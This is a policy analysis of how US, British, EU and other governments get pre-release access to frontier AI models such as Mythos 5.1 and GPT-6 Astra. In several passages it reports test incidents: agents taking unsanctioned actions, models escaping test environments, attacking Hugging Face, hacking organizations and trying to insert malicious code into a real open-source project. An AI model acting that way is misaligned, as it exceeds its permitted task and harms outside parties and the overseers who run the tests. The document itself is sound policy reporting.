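Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing beforehand, although comparable American organizations had access. According to the newspaper, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist to align with the Trump administration.

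OpenAI did give the institute GPT-6 Astra, which came out at about the same time, before its release. The Cabinet Office pointed this out when IT Pro raised the missing Anthropic test in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government's review. Both governments therefore examined at least this one model, though it is not public which did so first.

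UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the institute's account that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the recipient as Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026) had already complained, in a letter of September 7 published as *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne's letter does not mention Mythos 5.1.

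De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the model's release that "no organisations outside of the US had access". De Zoete added that the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as Astra. According to de Zoete, the institute's relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

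The letter was reassuring about the institute's work as a whole, but it did not explain the gap. It treated UK AISI like any other foreign organization that wanted to use Mythos 5.1. Testers, unlike customers, normally receive a model before the developer has decided who may use it.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, and it declined to comment to Politico. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the US request led to the decision, while Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far. Without the date of the request, outsiders cannot tell whether it came before September 1.

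The restriction to American organizations does not by itself explain the decision. eWeek points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organizations, yet UK AISI was able to test that model.

The July accident in UK AISI's hacking tests, which mainly involved Mythos 5, is one possible reason, though Anthropic has not cited it. Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations afterward and tightened its containment and monitoring. A company might well hesitate to give the next version to the same testers. But de Zoete's letter described a limit on every organization outside the United States, which is broader than one institute's accident would require.

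Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that the government was involved. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the company as saying it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad. Washington therefore had some influence over when foreign partners would get Mythos 5.1, whether or not ONCD had already made its request about UK AISI.

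The institute lost more than early access. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it gave government researchers its systems at several stages of development, including versions it never released, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Their findings had led the company to change its defenses. UK AISI could still study Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows.

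Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test does not predict behavior in the real world. UK AISI could also have checked this apparent improvement, and was well placed to do so because it had found the problem in the older model.

### Testing in turn and in parallel

ONCD asked for a delay, and whether a delay prevents a useful British test depends on the timing. In a hypothetical example, a model is ready on day 0 and due for release on day 30. The US review takes 30 days, the maximum under the June order, and the British test takes 14 days.

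| Arrangement | US review | British test | Release | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, release date kept | Days 0–30 | Days 30–44 | Day 30 | British findings arrive 14 days after release |
| In turn, release postponed | Days 0–30 | Days 30–44 | Day 44 | Findings arrive by release, which is 14 days late |
| In parallel | Days 0–30 | Days 0–14 | Day 30 | The developer has 16 days to act on British findings |
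| British test starts after nine days | Days 0–30 | Days 9–23 | Day 30 | The developer has seven days to act on British findings |

Testing takes 44 days if the two governments test in turn. If they test in parallel, it takes only as long as the longer test, so the British test does not delay the release. The 44 days also include no time for repairs, so if the developer needs a week to fix what the British find, the release moves to day 51.

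The two countries can still test in turn if the US review is short. The British test takes 14 days, so the US review would have to end by day 16 for the British to finish by day 30, or by day 9 to leave a week for repairs as well. If the two reviews are allowed to overlap, the same deadlines apply to the start of the British test. A fixed head start of nine days would give US agencies the first look and still leave the developer time to use both sets of findings.

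Under the June order, trusted partners may also get a model well before the public does. If partners get it on day 30 and the public on day 60, UK AISI could test it from day 30 to day 44 and leave 16 days for repairs, even after a full US review. This works only if the institute is among the partners, and for Mythos 5.1 the partners were all American.

Testing in turn has one advantage for quality. If the first team finds a weakness and the developer repairs it, the second team can check the repair. Teams that work at the same time may find the same weakness twice, and the developer has to support both at once. In the illustration, though, the 16 spare days give the British team time to retest a repaired version.

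The illustration also leaves out the US official's security reason. If the aim is to repair American systems before any foreign body has the model, testing in parallel defeats that aim, even if it fits the schedule. A short head start helps only to the extent that agencies can make the urgent repairs in that time.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give models to UK AISI before release without getting into trouble with the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

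Narayan announced the result in a speech in London the next day, saying the government had worked with Washington and the AI companies "to retain access" for the institute to the most powerful models "before they are released". Narayan said the talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland to meetings at the UN General Assembly in New York. The Telegraph credited the result to Narayan's own lobbying.

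Using the word "retain" avoided saying that Britain had lost anything. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit described the change more sharply, as reversing a policy that had required White House approval first. "Required" is a little strong for a request, but it may accurately describe how the companies understood it.

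Narayan promised access before release, but the announcement did not specify how many days the institute would get, whether it would receive versions without safeguards, or whether US agencies would still go first. These terms determine which row of the table applies. For example, an institute that receives a model the day before launch has access "before release" but can't complete a 14-day test.

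Narayan was asked how long the arrangement might last. The minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. The caution was sensible because the White House had made its request privately and, as far as the public record shows, withdrew it without a written commitment, so it could make another just as easily.

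British legislation would only partly solve the problem. Narayan has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a statutory requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from asking the company to withhold the model from the UK institute. A company facing both demands might delay its British launch.

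### Which later models reached the institute

The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which UK AISI was already testing. Google had said it would limit the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The British testers therefore had access to a restricted American model, which they did not get with Mythos 5.1. But press accounts of the September request named OpenAI and Anthropic as its recipients, so Google's cooperation does not show that either company resumed sharing.

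Both companies had launched new models on September 22, two days before Politico's story. Kelly asked them whether the models had gone to UK AISI, and neither had replied by publication.

| Model | Developer | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Tested before launch |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Tested in July, after the June controls ended |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before launch |
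| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test by October 12 |

On October 23, the AI Security Institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in July. For the study, the institute replayed the scenario with some newer Claude models. This does not establish that it had early access to them, because a tester can run such a replay on a model that is already on sale.

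The British government's silence about OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of whether the institute has their new models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from those two companies, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under that practice, the institute could have or lose access to either company's models without any minister telling the public.

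## American companies and other foreign testers

Several foreign governments besides Britain's deal directly with American AI developers. Since October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have signed agreements with institutes or ministries in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Most of these agreements concern research, testing methods or the use of AI, and none is known to promise access to a model before its release. The European Union, by contrast, can demand access by law and fine a company that refuses.

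### From Bletchley to UK AISI's present agreements

The companies first endorsed government testing at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On November 2, 2023, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten developers there, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders and developers recognised that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models, and the governments wanted tests both before and after deployment.

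No company promised at Bletchley to give a model to a foreign government. Governments accepted a role in making sure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", and said they would work with other governments "as appropriate". They also planned to share the results, when it was safe, with countries where the model would be used. Most of the developers were American, so under this plan the US government would have overseen most of the tests and the British government would have received the findings. US officials who later wanted their own agencies to test first could have cited the Bletchley text, but that text also included the plan to share results.

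By April 2024, eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had committed to giving Britain access to their technology for testing, according to *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024).

UK AISI has received models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, though not Mythos 5.1. These arrangements were still voluntary in August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

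Microsoft's British agreement of May 2026 is harder to classify. Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together and said they included work to test its frontier models, but its specific plans for Britain are all research, and it did not say when UK AISI would receive a model. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* described both agreements as covering pre-deployment testing, which goes further than Microsoft's announcement. The British agreement is best understood as research cooperation that may include early access.

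### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum on research cooperation with Anthropic on October 29, 2025. According to the summary in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides will exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate their models' abilities, limits and risks. The institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on May 29, 2026. It also covers cybersecurity and safety in particular industries, but the two sides agreed only to exchange views and explore further cooperation, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026).

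South Korea has agreements with three of the four companies. Google DeepMind announced a partnership on April 27, 2026, and plans to discuss safety frameworks and testing methods with the Korean institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces*. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute on June 16, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). The two will share benchmarks for high-risk fields and develop evaluations suited to Korean language and society. DigitalToday reports that they still had to settle the specific tasks and schedule after signing.

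Anthropic's Korean agreement, also from June, comes closest to testing. According to DigitalToday, the company signed it with the science ministry and agreed to cooperate with the Korean institute on safety evaluations of models and agents, including red-team tests. The announcement does not mention unreleased models.

In August the ministry confirmed that the Korean institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model in advance, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), and the ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one. It pointed out instead that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, as the Korean institute had done for Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The ministry counted only two such projects for Britain, both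 joint ones with the United States, leaving out the joint assessment of Kimi K3 published two weeks earlier.

### Singapore and Australia

Microsoft's memorandum with Singapore is the only one of these agreements known to address how governments should get access to frontier models. Microsoft signed it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator that also promotes the technology industry. It covers research, information sharing and a policy framework for "trusted access" (Malay Mail, 2026). According to TechNode Global, the partners and Singapore's institute will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could responsibly arrange access for purposes such as safety testing, and will write a white paper. The agreement therefore provides for research into access but does not yet grant it. The two sides signed it on June 12, hours before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic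 showed how quickly the US government could end such access.

Google's partnership with Singapore, announced on May 20, includes safety benchmarks in several languages and media. Singaporean agencies and Google are also testing how computer-operating agents behave in realistic settings, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*. This is practical research, and there is no sign that it gives Singapore early access to Google's models. OpenAI's memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry, which Singapore EDB lists among new industry partnerships, is mainly about putting AI to use and offers testers only goodwill.

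Australia has published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic, dated April 1, 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would share its findings on new abilities and risks with Australia's institute and take part in joint evaluations. The memorandum is vaguer. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions but doesn't mention joint evaluations or model access. It has no legal effect, and the two sides may make separate arrangements later.

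GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that Australia's agreement with Anthropic mirrors the company's arrangements with the US, British and Japanese institutes. But those arrangements differ greatly, because the US and British institutes have tested Claude models before release, while the Japanese memorandum concerns methods. Australia had little immediate use for early access. Its institute was still being set up in late May, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

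### Canada and access for defenders

On June 2, 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that the government had joined Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos (Global News, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was the user, according to *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026).

This access came before general release, but its purpose was to find flaws in the government's own software, not in the model. A defender might also notice problems with the model or its safeguards, but its job is not to look for them. Ten days after Solomon's announcement, Lutnick's order cut off all foreigners, including Canadians, from the successor model, Mythos 5.

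Canada's AI Safety Institute has a separate arrangement with OpenAI. Solomon announced in April that the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Such documents can show how a company makes decisions, but an institute cannot use them to check how a model behaves.

South Korea has sought access for defenders as well. In May it became the third country to join an OpenAI program that gives governments access to models for cybersecurity, and was trying to join Glasswing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*.

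### What EU law lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and has stricter rules for the most advanced models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

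Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to test a model after consulting a board of member states. It can do so if the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, but must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusal.

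The European Commission set out the details on July 20 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company does not see what the evaluators are trying. The company must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. Voluntary testers have to negotiate for each of these.

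The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In urgent cases, the July regulation also lets it block a model temporarily before formal proceedings begin, if there is preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can only impose fines and cannot restrict models in the European market. Scannell is more persuasive in doubting that a ban would achieve much if people can still reach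 the model over the internet.

The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the company discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks. It also has limited capacity. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies.

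Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they do not have to submit each model for testing or wait for approval before launching it.

The EU also appears to owe its first access to the newest American hacking models more to negotiation than to Article 92. In May, Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered the EU access to its cybersecurity features, while the EU had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. A Commission spokesman, quoted by IAPP, promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the enforcement powers began.

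In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both companies' models. It had received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but Mythos 5 only three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to share it. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to American organizations. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement. The law could have helped even if nobody used it, because a company may cooperate sooner when a regulator could compel it to.

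### The exemption for research and the planned investigations

The Commission's ability to examine a model before release depends partly on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organizations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

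Some lawyers argue that the Act cannot apply to such incidents. They say a model in an internal test is not on the European market, so the company has no duties under the Act for that model, however badly the test goes. The Act's wording gives this argument considerable support. There is also a policy reason for it, since a company has to be able to study a dangerous model before it can make the model safe.

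However, the exemption expressly does not cover testing in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating outside a controlled environment. His argument is persuasive about the harm an escaped agent does, but it is less clear that the text supports it, because a company whose agent escapes by accident never chose to run a real-world test.

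The Commission has given two answers that do not fit together well. In September it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, which could bring many unreleased models under the Act. In October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official took the narrower position that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, did not think the Commission's case-by-case approach gave enough legal certainty. He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to be broad.

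Under the October position, the Commission could demand to test an unreleased model only after the model had escaped. UK AISI has no legal power to demand tests, but it often receives models earlier than that.

The inquiries have moved slowly. After a meeting of the scientific panel on October 9, the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could come in January instead. The report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

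Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to present preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond.

### How the testers compare

The US government has two main ways to stop a foreign test. It can privately ask a company to withhold a model, as in September, or require an export license, as in June. How well either would work depends on what kind of access the tester has.

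| Tester | Legal basis | Timing of access | What it publishes | What the US government could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing center | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | Guidance; no report on a new American model since December 2024 | Stop or redirect the work itself |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Often before release | Findings on American and Chinese models | Ask companies to withhold models, or require licenses |
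| EU AI Office | AI Act | On legal demand; disputed for unreleased models | No evaluation under Article 92 is known | Require licenses, which could put a company in breach of EU law |
| ENISA | No formal demand is known | After release, or after other partners | No findings known | Ask companies to withhold models, or require licenses |
| South Korea's institute | Memoranda with companies | After release | Some results, such as those for Kanana | Block foreign use of American models, but not of Korean ones or of open models already downloaded |
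| Singapore's institute | Memoranda with companies | No early access promised | Reports on joint tests | The same as for South Korea |
| Japan's and Australia's institutes | Memoranda with companies | No access promised | Reports on joint tests | Discourage companies from sharing methods |
| Canada's cybersecurity center | Membership of Glasswing | Before general release, as a user | No findings known | Object to Anthropic's choice of partners, or require licenses |

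The EU's legal power could conflict directly with American law. The Commission can ask for weights, and US export rules apply more clearly to weights than to any other part of a model. If the Commerce Department refused a license, a company would risk American penalties for handing over the weights and a European fine for withholding them. No such case has arisen, and the Commission could avoid one by asking for less. A British request for the same model would not create this dilemma, because the company could decline it.

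### What companies gain and risk

Foreign testers can find problems that a company's own staff miss, especially in other languages. The Network's tests found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, so a Korean team that knows local slang and scams can improve a model sold in Korea. Common standards also save money, because a developer can pass one widely accepted test instead of ten national ones. Anthropic presented its Japanese memorandum as a step toward shared ways of assessing AI across borders.

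The agreements also help companies enter new markets. Dario Amodei signed the Japanese one on a trip to open Anthropic's Tokyo office, and the company's Korean agreement came a day after its Seoul office opened. The Australian agreement covers data centers, startups and training as well as safety. The safety work can still be sincere, but these commercial benefits explain why a company might want a signed agreement even when it commits the parties to very little.

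The most obvious danger for a company is an accident during testing. In UK AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had set up the tests, but the headlines also named Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving outsiders an unreleased model with weakened safeguards also gives people another opportunity to steal or misuse it. An independent institute may also publish findings that embarrass the company.

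A company that cooperates with a regulator also risks having its information used as evidence. The EU's July regulation protects business secrets, but a company that voluntarily supplies documents for an investigation agrees that the Commission may show them to the party under investigation. If that party is a competitor, its outside lawyers and technical experts could read the full versions under strict confidentiality terms. A memorandum with Japan's institute carries much less of this risk but gives the institute far less to examine.

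## The arguments for testing at home first and for testing with allies

Most people in this dispute accept that some government should examine a powerful American model before its release. They disagree about whether and when allied governments should also get access to it, and they often mix up three policies.

Denying access keeps a model from a foreign tester altogether, as the June directive did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Delaying access lets American agencies test first, as ONCD asked in September. Choosing partners means deciding which individual organizations get a restricted model, as Lutnick did with the June 26 list. These policies can overlap. A delay that lasts past the release date prevents a test before release, and a partner list with no foreign organizations shuts out every foreign institute.

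The need to patch American systems may justify delaying a close ally's access to a model, and fear of theft may justify care in choosing partners, but neither justifies denying a close ally access indefinitely.

### Why American agencies might go first

A senior US official defended ONCD's request as a chance to secure American systems first. The British government sees the same opportunity for itself. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, two British government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

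Repairs take much longer than tests, so a head start that lasted until the repairs were finished could go on almost indefinitely. The argument is also weaker for software that countries share. British and American hospitals run many of the same operating systems, and a fix from the software's maker protects both. The case is strongest for systems that only the US government uses, such as military networks, where a short delay while agencies deal with the most urgent flaws seems reasonable.

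Having fewer users also reduces the chances of theft or misuse. That reasonable worry was behind both the White House's objection to wider Mythos access and the June directive. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversary country from stealing their models.

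Irving's warning also weakens the case for shutting out allies. If a spy can steal a model from its developer, excluding UK AISI does not prevent that theft. A tester who uses a model on the developer's servers holds no copy of the weights, although stolen login details could still give an intruder access to a version without safeguards. Anthropic's June invitations would have expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organizations, and one government institute would add little risk to a group of that size. The risk of theft is a good reason to require strict security from every partner, rather than to exclude partners by nationality.

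Unreleased models also contain trade secrets, and members of Congress have worried about protecting them even when the tester is American. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to establish the US center in law, would bar the center from publishing a company's information without the company's consent. It would also bar any American government body from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. Congress cannot promise the same protection at an institute that operates under foreign law.

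Secrecy is a weak argument for keeping models from allied testers, because the secrets belong to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give UK AISI their models, and forbidding companies to share their secrets with an institute they trust does not protect those secrets. Secrecy is a better argument for withholding classified findings about a model, because those belong to the US government. The government can withhold the findings from an ally and still let the ally test the model.

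American officials do not appear to have cited bargaining power in public, but British politicians are aware of it. *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* (Hughes) reports that Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said the British government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States partly because of special access to American models. Jones was criticizing Prime Minister Andy Burnham for not joining a plan for global AI rules led by Norway and Finland. But Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in a speech at the United Nations that week, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

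Access to American models gives the United States influence over an ally only while the ally expects to keep that access. Hughes reports that British officials have told AI companies that they expect full visibility of new models, and have threatened to legislate for it. An ally that cannot count on American goodwill has more reason to carry out that threat.

### The accident in Britain's tests

Testing can itself cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an AI agent in a hacking evaluation in July tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no real-world harm from the attempt, but acknowledged that its decisions about the test had partly enabled the agent's behavior.

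Supporters of testing at home first could cite the accident as a reason to distrust foreign testers, although similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three Claude break-ins disclosed in July to a mistake in a private evaluator's setup. Anthropic later raised the count to four, all in evaluations built by the same partner, and searched its records without finding any others as serious. OpenAI's models also escaped from a test environment. The US center publishes too little about its own tests for outsiders to compare its record with the British one.

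The remedies do not depend on the tester's nationality either. UK AISI plans to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task. A developer could require these precautions of any tester. The accident is a fair reason to withhold models from an institute until it has fixed its procedures, but it does not show that the institute should wait for an American one to finish testing first. The accident also gave Anthropic and OpenAI evidence about how their models behave outside a simulation, which is one purpose of external testing.

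### Why allies might test at the same time

On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to Congress that would let companies share models with outside evaluators and testing partners "before or alongside" a review by the US center. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a "single institutional gatekeeper".

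The US center's duty to promote American interests abroad makes a second opinion from a body without that duty more valuable. UK AISI is not fully independent either, because it needs the companies' goodwill to get any access to their models. But the two bodies have different reasons to be lenient with a developer, so they are less likely to both play down the same problem.

An allied government's institute is better placed than private American evaluators to supply the second opinion, because it is more likely to have the capacity and the security clearances. This is particularly true in Britain, a longtime intelligence partner of the United States. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that private evaluators can replace government reviews, because they lack both, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

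Foreign testers also bring money. Britain allotted £240 million to its institute in 2025, according to reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, and the institute's annual budget is about eight times the US center's. Some of this money pays for finding weaknesses in American products, at no cost to American taxpayers. Congress could close the gap. A House draft bill in June would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, somewhat more than the British institute gets, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Science Committee's bill would authorize only $20 million. It would also let the center hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the usual rules on appointments and pay, so British staff would be hard to replace quickly.

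Allies have a stake in the results because their citizens use the same models and software. After ONCD's request became public, the British government said that the risks "do not stop at national borders", Business Standard reports. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had disclosed that week that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on a government website. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the attack happened during testing, so a model can harm an ally before anyone there can buy it.

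Allies benefit from US tests anyway, as American officials could point out, through repaired software and better safeguards. But American evaluators choose what to look for according to American priorities. They have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Korean, or whether the model can attack equipment that only European power companies use.

The argument from common standards is weaker as a reason for early access. OpenAI's *AI in America*, an earlier policy paper, calls for a US-led coalition to work toward shared safety standards, and bills in both houses of Congress would have the government form coalitions with allies on AI standards. But institutes can agree on methods by testing models that anyone can download, as the Network did. They need an unreleased model only if they want to apply the standard before it launches.

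OpenAI also presents its coalition as an alternative to a "growing patchwork" of state and international regulations. The argument is that a government with a well-informed tester of its own has less need to legislate. The record gives this argument limited support. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, when American and British testers were working closely together. Butcher reports that in October 2026 Narayan planned to warn AI companies that they could not be left to regulate themselves, in the same speech that announced Britain's continued access to their models. Sharing models probably reduces the likelihood only of laws that compel companies to hand models over. Avoiding such a law would still spare American companies conflicting instructions from two governments.

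### Bills and proposals in the United States

The Science Committee's bill, H.R. 9363, would make the center harder for a future administration to abolish. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it. The bill was introduced on June 18 and the committee approved it on June 25, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call (2026), and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported giving the center more than the bill's $20 million a year.

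The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Testing would stay voluntary, and the director would have no regulatory power. But the director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access would have been useful in June, when the center had little part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

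The bill would also allow, but not require, the director to share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. The director would decide whether to publish test results. The bill would not stop a White House office from privately asking a company to withhold a model from UK AISI. This section of the bill would expire five years after enactment.

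A Senate bill from February would also put the center into law. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the bill would create a coalition with allies to work on standards and research, and exclude China from standards coalitions unless it met certain trade conditions.

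Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want compulsory tests. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, a broader review than the one in Trump's June order.

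| Proposal | Evaluator | Test before release | Power to block a release | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | NSA and other agencies | Voluntary | None | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| H.R. 9363 | US testing center | Voluntary | None | No fixed period |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Mandatory | In general, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
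| OpenAI's June proposal | US testing center | Mandatory for the most capable models | None | A deadline set by law |

How the American AI Security Act affected allies would depend on the regulations the Commerce Department wrote under it. If sending a model to a foreign tester counted as deployment, UK AISI might have to wait up to 60 days. If it did not, both governments could test at the same time.

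OpenAI's plan is better for allied testers because it would protect a company's freedom to choose them. The center would recommend changes, the developer would decide whether to release the model, and the public would see the findings and the developer's response. Publication could put real pressure on a company, and it would be a change for the center, which now says nothing publicly about American models. Both OpenAI's plan and the Gottheimer bill would let a company release its model if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed agency therefore couldn't hold up a model for months, but Congress could make the mandatory test meaningless by underfunding it.

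The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticizes OpenAI's plan mainly because the evaluator could not block a release. When OpenAI renewed its call for mandatory rules in September, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that a large laboratory already does everything the rules would require, while a smaller company would have to build a new department to comply. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this concern because the test would apply only to the most capable models.

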